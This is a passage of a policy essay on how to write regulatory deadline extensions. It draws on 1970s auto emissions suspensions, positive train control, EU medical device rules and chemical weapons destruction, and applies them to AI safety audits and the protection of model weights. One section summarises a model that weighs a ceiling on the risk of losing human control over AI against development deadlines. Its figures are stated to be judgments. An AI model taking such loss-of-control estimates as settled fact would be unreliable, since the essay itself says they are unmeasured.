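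3. the applicant had shown that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
4. neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information indicated that technology was available.

In the model's terms, the good-faith condition was meant to deny relief to idle firms. The Academy's study gave the agency evidence from a source other than the companies asking for more time. The agency also had to hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days, early enough for carmakers to plan production.

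Five manufacturers applied for extensions in the spring of 1972. The EPA had data on 500 test vehicles, but only one had met the limits in actual tests, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which the limits applied. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, still refused all five applications in May. His staff had adjusted the test results for fuel, wear and replacement parts, and he concluded that the companies could probably comply.

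The four American applicants sued, and in February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the agency. The court accepted that the agency could predict progress but found this prediction too weak to outweigh real tests. The agency had based it on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car. The agency had also assumed that the Ford's emissions would fall as the car aged, whereas the Academy expected them to rise two and a half times.

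The D.C. Circuit then compared the two mistakes the EPA could make. If it wrongly granted the year, the air would be somewhat dirtier. The Academy expected the effect to be small, because the 1974 rules already cut hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 69% compared with uncontrolled cars. If the EPA wrongly refused, the industry might be unable to sell its 1975 models. In theory the EPA could then shut the industry down, but the court thought it would "undoubtedly never" do so, since about one American job in seven depended on car production. The court concluded that a wrongful refusal was the greater risk. The incentive model omits this comparison, which favoured delay here because the 1974 rules had already achieved much of the reduction in emissions.

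An agency lawyer had suggested that wrongly refusing an extension was the easier mistake to correct, because the EPA could relax the standard later. The court answered that a late relaxation would hurt whichever company had taken the deadline seriously. Ford appeared to be ahead in 1972, and cleaner cars of that period drove worse. If the EPA relaxed the standard after Ford had tooled up, Ford would have to sell those cars against rivals that had not made the effort. The same worry has returned in Europe, where a thesis on carmakers' investment (Petersson, 2026) models how a regulator's credibility affects spending that firms cannot reverse. A regulator that is going to give relief should decide to do so before diligent firms commit their money.

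### How the extra year worked

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension on 11 April 1973. The U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' hearing record, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), reprints his decision and the reasons for it. By the time he decided, three of six cars in General Motors' latest test fleet had met the 1975 limits after 50,000 miles, and two more had almost done so. His staff estimated, with 95% confidence, that General Motors could certify at least 93% of its sales, Ford 55%, American Motors and International Harvester 26% each, and Chrysler none. The industry total was 66%, too little to satisfy basic demand for cars.

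Ruckelshaus was more worried about production. Nobody had mass-produced catalytic converters, the devices that burn off pollutants in the exhaust, and the industry would need more than ten million in one year. Carmakers had an interest in predicting trouble, and Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted their warnings alone. But some makers of catalyst parts, who stood to lose business from a delay, gave similar warnings. A regulator trying to tell a real obstacle from an excuse can likewise look for witnesses who would gain if the extension were refused.

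The extension also came with interim limits. Cars sold nationally in 1975 could emit only about half as much as the 1974 rules allowed. California, with about a tenth of national sales, got stricter limits that in practice required catalysts on every new passenger car sold there. All manufacturers therefore had to learn to make catalysts on a limited scale before the full standard applied.

The relief made little distinction between firms, however. General Motors, which could nearly comply, and Chrysler, which could not certify any model with confidence, received the same extra year. A company that expected industry-wide relief had less reason to catch up, though Chrysler's result does not prove that it had been idle. Ruckelshaus had a practical reason to treat the firms alike, since a stricter national limit could have forced catalysts onto most of the weakest company's cars while sparing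 the strongest company.

The figures are also some evidence that the 1972 refusal did some good. Ruckelshaus found impressive progress in the eleven months after it, when companies had to prepare for 1975 while their case was in court. General Motors, which the court had described as trailing Ford, could now sell far more cars that complied. Some of this progress would have happened anyway, and the companies knew they might win in court, so nobody can say how much the refusal contributed.

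The court had described the 1976 date as absolute and expected the one-year safety valve to strengthen it. The date lasted just over a year after the suspension. In 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress moved the standard to 1977 and allowed another one-year suspension, which the manufacturers applied for. A *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975) reported that EPA officials thought this might be the toughest set of decisions they had yet faced. The hearings had also revealed that the converters on 1975 cars produced sulfuric acid (White House, 1975). The agency granted the suspension, and in 1977 Congress set new dates again.

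| Date | Who decided | First model year for the 90% cut |
|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | Congress, in the original requirement | 1975 |
| April 1973 | EPA, by suspension | 1976 |
| June 1974 | Congress, by amendment | 1977 |
| March 1975 | EPA, by suspension | 1978 |
| August 1977 | Congress, by amendment | 1980 for hydrocarbons, 1981 for carbon monoxide |

The full hydrocarbon standard therefore arrived five years late and the carbon monoxide standard six. Suspensions account for two of those years, and Congress added the rest. Removing the extension clause in 1970 would probably not have produced a firm deadline, especially since the bill's main sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, had told colleagues that he expected Congress to act if a shutdown looked likely. But including the clause did not stop Congress from postponing the extended deadline either. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*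 describes the period as one of unmet standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement hampered by court disputes.

Yet cars became much cleaner while the final deadline kept moving. An uncontrolled car emitted 8.7 grams of hydrocarbons and 87 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. The national limits for 1975 were 1.5 and 15 grams, a reduction of 83% in each, and MECA reports that the industry met the interim standards. The technology kept improving in the 1980s and 1990s, when engineers used computers to optimise combustion, according to an account of the programme by the research organisation Equitable Growth (2016). The law got most of its reduction on time because firms that received extra time still had to meet a demanding interim limit.

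### When no schedule can keep both promises

The carmakers in 1973 were close to a solution, and the agency could measure how close. Regulators may not be able to measure this for duties that depend on new AI safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how productive that research will be.

Gan considers two promises. A *risk ceiling* caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A *development deadline* caps how many months late any level of AI capability may arrive, compared with development at full speed, in order to keep the leading developer ahead of a rival. Unlike a compliance deadline, which sets when a firm must meet a duty, a development deadline limits how long safety work may delay progress, so a developer could break it by being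 too careful.

The calculation covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task:

1. At full speed, this takes 18 months. A rival would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, so development may take at most 30 months.
2. Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows. Safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
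3. If the developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months. The minimum is therefore 17.2 months.

The safety work takes at least 17.2 months, and 30 are available. If safety research turned out to be half as productive as assumed, the minimum would double to 34.4 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Keeping both requires at least 57% of the assumed productivity (17.2 ÷ 30), and more in practice, because that figure assumes the developer uses all its computing power for safety and leaves none for development.

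Gan also gives a plan that would work if productivity were at least 69% of the assumed level. The developer spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development path twelve months late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the same development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At 69%, this would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers would get nothing until the thirtieth month and lose 13% of the value of five years' services. The paper does not settle whether any plan works if productivity is between 57% and 69% of the assumed level.

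**These inputs are judgments.** The 18 months, the 12-month lead and the 75% risk at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI researchers in surveys that Gan cites put the risk at 5 to 10%. A lower risk would not change the 57% or the 69%, because Gan sets the ceiling in proportion to the risk, but it would change how much a regulator should sacrifice to meet the ceiling. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms. The model also assumes that the developer obeys the rule, which the incentive model does not assume.

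Drafters can use the logic without trusting the numbers. Suppose a law forbids a developer to train a stronger model until its risk falls below a set level, but also guarantees that no such pause will last more than a year. If research doesn't lower the risk enough within that year, the two provisions conflict. Granting an extension for good-faith effort doesn't resolve the conflict, because it breaks the one-year limit. The law should state in advance which provision takes priority.

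### Choosing which outcome to fix

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) examines a similar choice between taxing pollution and capping it. A tax fixes what a firm pays per tonne but lets the amount of pollution vary, while a cap fixes the amount and lets the cost vary. When the regulator does not know the cost of cutting pollution, a cap is better if the harm from each extra tonne rises steeply, and a tax is better if the cost of cutting rises steeply.

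Gan applies the comparison to AI. Under a risk ceiling, the level of danger is fixed, so the delay varies. In the worked example, the delay is 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. If a rule instead fixes how a developer divides its computing power, the danger varies while the development dates stay fixed. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule of this kind that slowed development by a year would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer with dangerous models in operation.

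With a fixed deadline, the compliance date is certain, but the cost of complying, or the number of firms in breach, can vary. Regulators can limit that cost by granting extensions under set conditions, but firms may then comply later, which exposes the public to risk for longer if the product stays in use.

Whether the deadline for an AI duty should be fixed or extendable depends mainly on why a developer might miss it. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident is within the developer's control, so a developer that makes an honest effort will rarely be late. A fixed deadline is better for these duties because an extension would mostly reward developers that put off the work.

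A developer can miss a deadline for an independent audit despite honest effort, because it relies on outside auditors. The regulator has a fair chance of recognising a developer that hasn't tried, since it can check for a signed contract or ask the auditor what went wrong. An extension therefore makes sense if the developer already has safety controls that limit the harm in the meantime, as the 1974 limits did for cars. The extension should also require some work during the extra months, such as an audit of the most important controls.

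Protecting a dangerous model against theft is harder. A developer may try and still fail, outsiders may struggle to judge whether it tried seriously, and one failure could do great damage. For a duty like this, the law should set the level of protection and let the developer choose the date, provided it does not use the model until the protection is in place. The developer may then take as long as it needs, because most of the harm from delay falls on the developer.

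## Writing the conditions for an extension

An extension clause sets out in advance which late developers get more time. Two clauses from other industries show how much depends on the wording. One gave US railroads more time to install a safety system, and the other gave European medical device makers more time to have their products certified.

The American system, *positive train control*, connects computers on trains with radios and trackside equipment, and slows or stops a train when its driver fails to. It must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering track where crews are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. In September 2008 a commuter train hit a freight train head-on in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles, killing 25 people. The next month Congress ordered railroads to have the system working on their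 busiest passenger and toxic-cargo lines by 31 December 2015.

Nearly all the railroads expected to miss the original deadline, according to *Positive Train Control* (Fleming, 2018), testimony by an official of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to 31 December 2018 for every railroad and required little more than a revised plan in return. The only conditional extension was a further period of up to two years, which Congress told the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, to grant to railroads that met six conditions.

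In Europe the obstacle was a shortage of certifiers. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, most devices that pose more than a low risk need a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Devices certified under the older rules could stay on the market until 26 May 2024 at the latest, but there were too few notified bodies to recertify them all by then. In March 2023 the European Union adopted Regulation 2023/607, which moved the date to 31 December 2027 for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, and to 31 December 2028 for most others. A manufacturer got the extra time only if it met several conditions, two of them with dates:

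- By 26 May 2024 it had to have a quality management system that met the new rules and a formal application lodged with a notified body.
- By 26 September 2024 it had to have a signed agreement with that body.

### Who may apply, and by when

Railroads often run trains on track that another company owns. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Alternative Schedule* (2018), a set of slides for applicants, the owner of the track normally applied for the extension, which automatically covered the other railroads running there. The few passenger railroads without their own implementation plan also had to show that they met the conditions, either through the owner's application or in a separate one.

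An AI law needs a similar rule for cases where one company's compliance depends on another's. If a developer has until July to finish its audit, the law should settle whether a company selling a product built on the developer's model also has until July.

Congress let railroads apply for an extension until the deadline itself, the last day of 2018, but a railroad had to meet every condition before it could apply. In September 2018, 32 of the 40 railroads then subject to the requirement told the GAO that they, or the owner of their track, would need an extension, but only one had applied. The FRA expected the number needing one to be higher.

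The FRA had 90 days to decide on each request, and the applicant's deadline was extended automatically until it did. An application filed on 31 December would have kept a railroad within the law until the end of March, even if the FRA then refused it. This rule protects honest applicants from slow officials, but it also lets an unqualified railroad gain three months just by applying. A drafter can keep the protection and limit the abuse by giving the automatic extension only to firms that apply at least three months before the deadline.

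Applicants also need to know early what will qualify them for an extension. The FRA explained its procedure at a symposium in June 2018, six and a half months before the deadline. One railroad's representative told the GAO that he learned only then that a cheaper form of testing might qualify, and a couple of railroads would have liked the information a year or two sooner.

The European clause avoided the year-end rush differently, by splitting its conditions over two dates. A manufacturer could get the extension with an application alone, but lost it if it had no signed agreement four months later. This lets the law admit firms before everything is ready and still remove those that go no further than applying.

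### What the applicant must already have done

The six conditions for railroads stand in the U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* (2018). A railroad had to have:

1. installed all the hardware listed in its plan;
2. acquired all the radio spectrum that the system needed;
3. completed the required employee training;
4. put a new schedule in its plan, ending as soon as practicable and no later than 31 December 2020;
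5. certified in writing that it would comply fully by the date in that schedule;
6. begun advanced testing, on a scale that depended on its size.

Congress used completed work as its evidence of a railroad's effort, and nothing in this list concerns why the railroad was late. Completed work is easier to check than a company's good faith because a regulator can count radios on locomotives.

Firms may complete only the work that the regulator counts. The hardware condition covered only equipment, not the software or the work of putting the system into operation. The training condition covered only staff on track where the system was already being tested or used. A railroad could meet both conditions with a system that had never stopped a train, so the regulator had to rely on the testing condition to find out whether the system worked.

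Advanced testing meant a *revenue service demonstration*, in which trains carrying ordinary passengers or freight run with the system switched on under set conditions. The seven largest freight railroads and Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had to be running the demonstration or the finished system on more than half of the track where the system was required. Other railroads had to do so on only one section of line, or they could meet "any other criteria established by the Secretary" of Transportation.

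Those last words let the FRA accept substitute criteria. It told smaller railroads that starting field testing, an earlier stage that checks the components and how they work together on the track, might be enough. Sixteen railroads planned to use substitutes, and for twelve of them the substitute was field or laboratory testing. FRA officials had told the GAO that railroads took one to three years, and about two on average, to get from the start of field testing to the start of a demonstration. At that average pace, a railroad that began field testing at the end of 2018 would have started its demonstration, the hardest test, just as its extension ran out, and would still have needed certification.

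There was a case for leniency. Without the substitutes, up to sixteen railroads, twelve of them commuter lines, would have been in breach at the start of 2019, and the FRA did not think such railroads were necessarily more likely to miss the final deadline. But leniency left little time to react if the tests went badly. At the end of 2019, four railroads were still in field testing, and none of them had expanded testing to more of its track in the previous nine months.

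A drafter who wants to allow substitutes should list them in the law and set a separate deadline for the postponed step. Congress could have let a commuter railroad qualify with field testing but required it to begin a demonstration by the end of 2019. A railroad that missed that date would have lost its extension a year early.

### Who has to prove it

The railroad had to demonstrate to the regulator's satisfaction that it met each condition. The FRA also asked applicants to explain why their proposed date was "as soon as practicable". Without that requirement, every applicant would have had reason to ask for the full two years.

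Most of the evidence came from reports that railroads were already filing. From March 2016, the law required each railroad to report annually until it finished. Each report compared the hardware installed, staff trained and spectrum acquired with the yearly totals in the railroad's plan. It also gave the route miles on which the system was in demonstration or in use, and any remaining technical or funding problems. The government had to publish each report within 60 days, without trade secrets or security-sensitive details. The FRA also used its investigative powers to demand quarterly reports.

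Each railroad chose its own yearly totals. The FRA could insist that a plan be complete, but Congress barred it from approving or disapproving the revised plans. It could still fine a railroad for missing the totals in its plan, and in 2017 and 2018 it fined railroads for missing hardware and spectrum milestones. A company that sets its own milestones will be tempted to leave most of the work to the last year. But it also has less excuse for missing them, and the regulator doesn't have to argue over every plan.

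From May 2017 the FRA used the quarterly figures to warn railroads that were likely to miss both the deadline and the conditions for an extension. It raised the bar as the deadline approached:

| Progress as of | Share of hardware below which a railroad was "at risk" | Railroads at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2016 | 50% | 17 |
| 31 December 2017 | 80% | 15 |
| 31 March 2018 | 85% | 12 |
| 30 June 2018 | 90% | 9 |

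In eighteen months, the number of lagging railroads almost halved, even though the test became much harder. The industry was finishing the work required to qualify for an extension, but the figures do not prove that the extension conditions caused the improvement, since the same railroads also faced fines and the deadline itself. From September 2017 to June 2018, the number of commuter railroads in the demonstration stage rose only from six to eight out of 28.

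The reports were limited because the companies supplied the figures themselves and track owners reported on their whole systems at once. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, pointed out in its *Testimony Before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation United States Senate* (2019) that the reports didn't show how far Amtrak had got on other companies' lines. The same problem could arise when a developer runs its models in several cloud companies' data centres, unless the law requires a separate figure for each.

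### Who decides

The FRA had little discretion to refuse an extension. It had to approve any request that met the conditions, and to notify the railroad of any deficiencies within 45 days so that the railroad could correct them before the decision. Limited discretion protects applicants from favouritism and the regulator from pressure by applicants. The FRA could, however, define substitute criteria, and most of the leniency in practice came from that power.

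Deciding on extensions still took the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) a lot of work, and it also had to review test requests, revised plans, and safety plans of about 5,000 pages each. Nine of the 40 railroads named the FRA's resources or review times as a problem. The FRA at first told railroads that it had no time to look at drafts, but it later found that reviewing them improved the applications and sped up the whole process.

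Europe had far too many medical devices for regulators to review each extension request. Regulation 2023/607 therefore gave the extra time automatically to every manufacturer that met the conditions, with the notified body's signature as the main outside check. Automatic extensions suit a duty with thousands of applicants, where a simple document can prove each step. An audit duty for frontier developers covers only a few companies, so a regulator can read each request.

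### How long it lasts and whether it can be renewed

Congress capped the railroads' extension at 24 months and gave the FRA no power to renew it. At first the extra time produced few finished systems. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020) found that four railroads had finished by the end of 2018 and that the FRA had given nearly all the others an extension. Between March and December 2019, no other railroad finished, and 24 of the 42 stayed at the same stage of the work.

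That count understates the progress made in 2019. Fourteen railroads moved up a stage, and several others extended their demonstrations to much more of their track. But in February 2020 the FRA still considered eight railroads at risk of missing the final date, and some had schedules so tight that "losing a day is like losing a week," as one commuter railroad's representative put it.

The railroads met the deadline. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) reported in a quarterly update that the system governed 99.6% of the required route miles by 30 September 2020, with about 223 miles left. On 29 December, two days before the deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was in operation on all 57,536 required miles and that it had certified every track owner's system. The regulator relied on what the railroads reported about *interoperability*, the ability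 of one railroad's trains to work with another's system.

The total number of railroads differs between sources. There were 41 early in 2018, until one commuter railroad qualified for an exception by running one fewer train on one day of the week. The GAO's count of 40 in September 2018 included 28 commuter railroads, and its count of 42 in April 2020 included 30. The FRA's final count of 41 included 28 commuter railroads, but five smaller freight railroads instead of four. The "32 of 40" that expected an extension and the "four of 42" that finished in 2018 are therefore drawn from slightly different groups. A regulator can avoid this by publishing a list of the firms the duty applies to and recording each addition and removal.

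The ban on renewal probably helped, since railroads acted as if they believed it would be enforced. By April 2020, four of the twelve railroads that the GAO interviewed had discussed or begun contingency plans, which for some meant suspending services or running buses. The FRA had received no requests to waive the requirement by early that month, even though the pandemic had begun. However, railroads also received about $3.4 billion in federal grants and loans, and the head of the FRA had promised to recommend the maximum fine for any that missed the deadline. Nobody can separate the effect of the ban from the effects of the money and the threatened fines.

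The FRA was also prepared to count a railroad as complete even if its staff still used manual procedures where the software for crossing between two railroads' territory was not ready. A fixed final deadline puts pressure on the regulator to define completion generously, so the law should define it before anyone is late.

Under the dates adopted in 2023, Europe's extension gives the last devices until the end of 2028, so it was too early in October 2026 to judge whether the extra years would be enough. Unlike the railroad clause, the regulation sets an earlier end date for the products that could do the most harm.

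### What protects the public in the meantime

Sumwalt (2018), in *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*, testified as chairman of the NTSB, which investigates rail accidents, that positive train control could have prevented 22 accidents since the 2008 law. Those accidents killed 29 people. Some of the deaths, including eight in Philadelphia in May 2015, came before the original deadline, so the postponement did not cause them. At least two fatal accidents, which killed five people in total, happened after that deadline, during the three-year extension that Congress had given every railroad.

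In December 2017, an Amtrak train in DuPont, Washington, entered a curve at 78 miles per hour, where the limit was 30, and derailed onto a motorway. The crash killed three passengers and injured 65 other people, according to the NTSB's *Amtrak Passenger Train 501 Derailment, DuPont, Washington, December 18, 2017* (2019). The train was the first regular service on a rebuilt line. The line's owner had identified the need for positive train control at that curve and was installing it, but trains started running before the system worked. The NTSB found that the system would have stopped the train before the curve.

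Congress had written an interim safeguard. A December 2015 law required passenger railroads to survey every place where the speed limit fell by more than 20 miles per hour and to plan warnings for drivers. No railroad's plan included the DuPont curve, because the line had not yet been upgraded when railroads did their surveys and the law did not require them to update the plans. Amtrak intended to add crew warnings there in January 2018, several weeks after the first train ran.

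In February 2018, an Amtrak train in Cayce, South Carolina, ran through a switch in the wrong position and hit a parked freight train, killing the Amtrak engineer and conductor. Positive train control "could have avoided this accident", an investigator said in MPR News' *U.S. investigators say deadly Amtrak train crash preventable* (2018). The signals in the area were off because the freight company CSX was working on them, partly to prepare for positive train control. The NTSB's *Amtrak Passenger Train Head-on Collision with Stationary CSX Freight Train* gives the probable cause as CSX's failure to assess and reduce the risk of running trains without signals.

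Nine days after the collision, the NTSB urged the FRA to require the first train past such a switch to slow down, but the FRA proposed an advisory that railroads would not have to follow.

The DuPont case is a reason for interim safeguards to cover whatever a firm adds during the delay, since a list the developer draws up on the first day will omit a model it releases in the fourth month. Cayce shows that the work of complying can also create a hazard. An outside auditor needs access to a developer's models and internal systems, and each new access point gives thieves another way in. The conditions of an extension should therefore include security for the audit.

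Congress also protected railroads that installed the system early. A railroad whose new system broke down would normally have had to restrict its trains, while a railroad with no system could run as before. The 2015 act suspended those restrictions for a time, as long as the railroad stayed at least as safe as it had been before installation. A similar rule for AI would let a developer that commissions its audit early correct the faults the auditor finds before any penalty applies.

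### Which causes of delay to excuse

Neither clause named the causes it excused, but the conditions had that effect.

| Cause of delay | US railroads | European medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| The firm started late or lacked money | No extension if hardware, spectrum or training was incomplete | Excused if the manufacturer met the dates in 2024 |
| A supplier was late | Excused for software, but not for hardware | Excused only if the manufacturer still met the dates in 2024 |
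| Another firm in the same system was not ready | Excused until the end of 2020 | No provision |
| The certifier was slow | Excused until the end of 2020 | Excused until the end of 2027 or 2028 |
| The firm changed its product | No provision | Extension lost if the change was significant |

The European clause gave a manufacturer that first approached a notified body in May 2024 the same end date as one that had been waiting for two years. This served the clause's purpose of keeping devices available to patients, but it did not reward manufacturers for applying early. The American clause was stricter about things a railroad could buy than about things that depended on others.

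A drafter can start from the same division for AI. A developer does not control whether the regulator has published an auditing standard, whether a qualified auditor is available, or whether the government has granted the auditor's staff security clearance. But it decides when to look for an auditor, how quickly to grant access, how many people to assign to answer questions, and whether to replace the model halfway through the audit. The developer is also responsible if it fails the audit. An extension should allow time to finish the audit, without giving the developer more time to hide a bad result.

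Many delays have both kinds of cause. American railroads had two suppliers of onboard computers and three of trackside equipment to choose from, and 14 of 40 railroads complained of problems with suppliers and contractors. But one supplier told the GAO that it had the most trouble finding time for railroads that had started late, because earlier customers already had contracts. In a shortage of auditors, the last developer to look for one would likewise find none free, and would truthfully report that none was available.

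To decide whether to grant an extension, the regulator can ask whether the delay would have happened even if the developer had taken each of its own steps on time. Suppose the law tells developers to approach auditors nine months before the deadline. A developer that asked three qualified auditors by then, on normal commercial terms, and has their dated refusals should get an extension. One that first asked three months before the deadline should not, even if its refusal letters are otherwise the same. The law should require normal terms because a developer could otherwise create a shortage by offering half the usual fee or demanding that the auditor keep its findings secret.

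**Developers should not have to apply for an extension when the cause affects all of them.** If the regulator publishes its standard four months late, every developer loses the same four months, and making each one prove it wastes the developer's time and the regulator's. The law can instead move the deadline for all of them by the length of the regulator's delay, up to the longstop, and keep applications for problems specific to one developer.

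### Whether to hold back more capable models

An extension lets a developer keep operating without the protection the law requires. Should it also let the developer train or release a more powerful system in the meantime?

After DuPont, the NTSB recommended that the FRA ban passenger trains from new or upgraded lines until positive train control was working there. The European regulation has a comparable limit. A device keeps its extra time only if it still meets the old rules, poses no unacceptable risk, and has had no significant change in design or purpose. In both cases the reasoning is that a delay is tolerable for a product whose risks are already known, but much less so for a new one. This reasoning is stronger for AI, because the best models may become much more capable even during a six-month extension.

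A ban on new releases also gives the developer a reason to finish. In the incentive model, an extension backfires when idle firms can get it while giving up little, and a developer that cannot launch its next model gives up more. The ban would also keep a late developer from launching ahead of competitors that paid for their audits on time.

However, a developer with a good excuse has by definition done nothing wrong. If its auditor goes bankrupt, a ban could cost it far more than the audit, and it would lose customers to a rival whose auditor stayed in business. The remaining auditors could charge it almost anything. A freeze can also keep a worse product in use, since a new model may resist misuse better than the one it replaces. Medical device manufacturers face this problem too, because they lose their extension if they make an improvement that counts as a significant change.

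"More capable" is also hard to define. Test scores are open to dispute, and a developer could release its next model in ten small steps, none of them significant on its own.

The case for banning training during an extension is weaker than the case for banning release. Training is harder for outsiders to observe, and interrupting a training run is expensive. Unless the duty concerns training itself, most of the danger arises when people start to use the finished model. Those people include the developer's own staff, so a ban on public release alone would leave a large gap. The duty to protect models against theft is an exception, because a thief can steal a model that nobody has released. A developer with an extension on that duty should not be allowed to train a more valuable model.

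On balance, the drafter should let existing models stay in use and bar any new model from release and from general internal use until the audit is complete. To avoid arguments about capability, "new" can mean any model not in use on the day the extension began, apart from updates that only correct faults or strengthen safeguards. A developer whose delay is entirely someone else's fault should be allowed to launch a new model before the audit is complete if an independent reviewer has checked the few controls that matter most, such as those against theft and against help with weapons. This exception removes most of the unfairness, but not all, because reviewers may be hard to find when auditors are scarce.

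### Checklist for an extension clause

The defaults below suit a duty that covers a few frontier developers and depends on an outside party. The periods are judgements, and a drafter should adjust them to how long the work takes.

| Decision | Default | When to choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | The developer that owes the duty, with a rule on whether its business customers are covered | Customers have duties of their own that they could meet without the developer |
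| Closing date | Three months before the deadline | The cause arose later; then within two weeks of it |
| Work already done | Two or three steps that an outsider can check, each with a date | Never accept an unlisted substitute |
| Excused causes | A closed list of outside causes, if the developer took its own steps on time | The cause affects everyone; then move the date for all |
| Proof | From the developer, with dated documents from the third party | The regulator already holds the evidence |
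| Decision | By the regulator within 45 days, with published reasons; it must approve if the conditions are met | Hundreds of firms will apply; then make the extension automatic |
| Effect of a pending request | The deadline waits for the decision | The request was late or plainly incomplete |
| Length | As long as the third party needs, up to six months | Shorter for the duties that guard against the worst harm |
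| Renewal | Once, on fresh evidence, and never past the longstop | No renewal if the developer missed a step during the first extension |
| Interim protection | No new models, security for the audit, and a review of the most important controls | Add a training ban if the duty concerns theft or training |
| Early end | The extension lapses if the developer misses a dated step or gave false information | A short period to correct a minor error |

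## Requiring progress reports and checking them

A regulator that has granted an extension needs to know whether the developer is using the extra time. In the incentive model, an extension encourages work only if idle firms rarely get relief, but a developer can meet every condition for an extension and stop work once it is granted. The developer's progress reports should let a sceptical outsider distinguish a justified delay from idleness while there is still time to change the outcome.

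### What a report should contain

For each milestone, the developer should give:

1. the milestone in its original words, with its original date and the result that counts as meeting it;
2. what it has achieved, with evidence that someone else can check;
3. the cause of any delay, and the day it learned of the problem;
4. a revised date, and the total delay since the original one;
5. the protection that applies until the work is finished.

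The regulator and developer should agree on milestones before the extension begins, because a developer that writes them afterwards can base them on whatever it finished. Each progress report should state the total delay, because a developer that slips by a month at a time may never look very late.

Suppose a developer has extra time to protect its *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would copy. One milestone is that nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval. Here is a bad entry, invented for illustration:

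> Weight security is on track. We have hired eleven security engineers, invested heavily in access controls and completed most of the planned work. The rest will follow in the coming months.

A good entry about the same facts might read:

> Our milestone, set on 5 January 2028, was to require two people's approval to copy weights on all four computer clusters that hold them by 1 March 2028. We missed it, with three clusters complying by that date. Outside testers used one employee's login to try to copy weights ten times on each cluster. All 30 attempts failed on the three finished clusters, and six of ten succeeded on the fourth. The regulator has the test report. The fourth cluster runs older software that cannot require a second approval. We learned this on 2 February and told the regulator on 4 February, but we should have checked before agreeing to the date. The new date is 12 April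 2028, six weeks after the original. As an interim measure, we removed our newest model from the fourth cluster on 3 February. Six named employees can reach the older model stored there.

Every factual statement in the bad entry could be true, and a thief could still steal the weights. The good entry discloses a failure that was partly the developer's fault, but it gives the regulator a much better reason to be patient. The public version should leave out the fourth cluster's weakness until the developer has fixed it.

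### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, combined staged limits, extensions, reports and inspections in one schedule. FAS's copy of the treaty's detailed rules, the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, lists the stages for Category 1 weapons, the most dangerous class, which includes sarin and mustard gas.

| Due | Minimum share of Category 1 weapons destroyed |
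|---|---|
| 29 April 2000 | 1% |
| 29 April 2002 | 20% |
| 29 April 2004 | 45% |
| 29 April 2007 | 100% |

The 1% stage meant that a state needed a working destruction plant long before it had to destroy much. A state that expected to miss an intermediate stage had to apply 180 days ahead, and an extension did not excuse it from the next stage. To move the final date, it had to apply a year ahead with its reasons and a detailed plan. The extension had to be as short as possible and could not run past 29 April 2012, five years after the original date. The treaty did not limit the number of extensions, and in OPCW's *Extension of the Final Deadline for the Destruction by Libya* (2011) the member states moved a date they had already set for Libya in 2009.

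A state with a final extension had to report every 90 days to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The state also filed a plan before each year's work and a report afterwards giving the amounts destroyed at each plant. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored the plants in person and with instruments, so the Council did not have to rely on the state's own count. India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, reports 2,053 inspections.

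Six states had declared stockpiles by 2006, and five of them received extensions that December, according to OPCW's *Annual Chemical Weapons Convention Conference Concludes* (2006). *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), a legal analysis, reports that South Korea finished five months before its new deadline and India one month before. Albania, the sixth state, had only sixteen tons to destroy, but its incinerator burned out. It told the Council two days before its 2007 deadline that it would be late, never asked for an extension, and finished in July. Albania therefore violated the treaty with a delay of less than three months, while Russia remained in compliance for five years because it had requested and received an extension.

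Russia and the United States had far more to destroy, about 40,000 and 28,000 tons. Russia's trouble was clear by October 2003, when the members agreed in principle that it could miss the deadline for destroying 45% of its stockpile. They set a new date only in December 2006, more than two and a half years after the old one had passed. OPCW's *Proposal by the Russian Federation on Setting a Specific Date* (2006) gives the new date as 31 December 2009 and the deadline for the whole stockpile as 29 April 2012, which left Russia 28 months to destroy the last 55%.

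The annual figures gave more than a year's warning that Russia and the United States would miss the April 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. At the end of 2010, with sixteen months left, Russia had destroyed 49% of its stockpile and needed to destroy about 3.2 percentage points a month to finish on time. The United States had destroyed 83% and needed about one point a month. OPCW figures show that Russia had reached 60% and the United States 90% by the end of 2011, gains of only 11 and seven points over the whole year.

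### After the final date failed

The treaty allowed no further extension. On 1 December 2011, in OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), the members decided what would happen if Russia, the United States or Libya missed the date:

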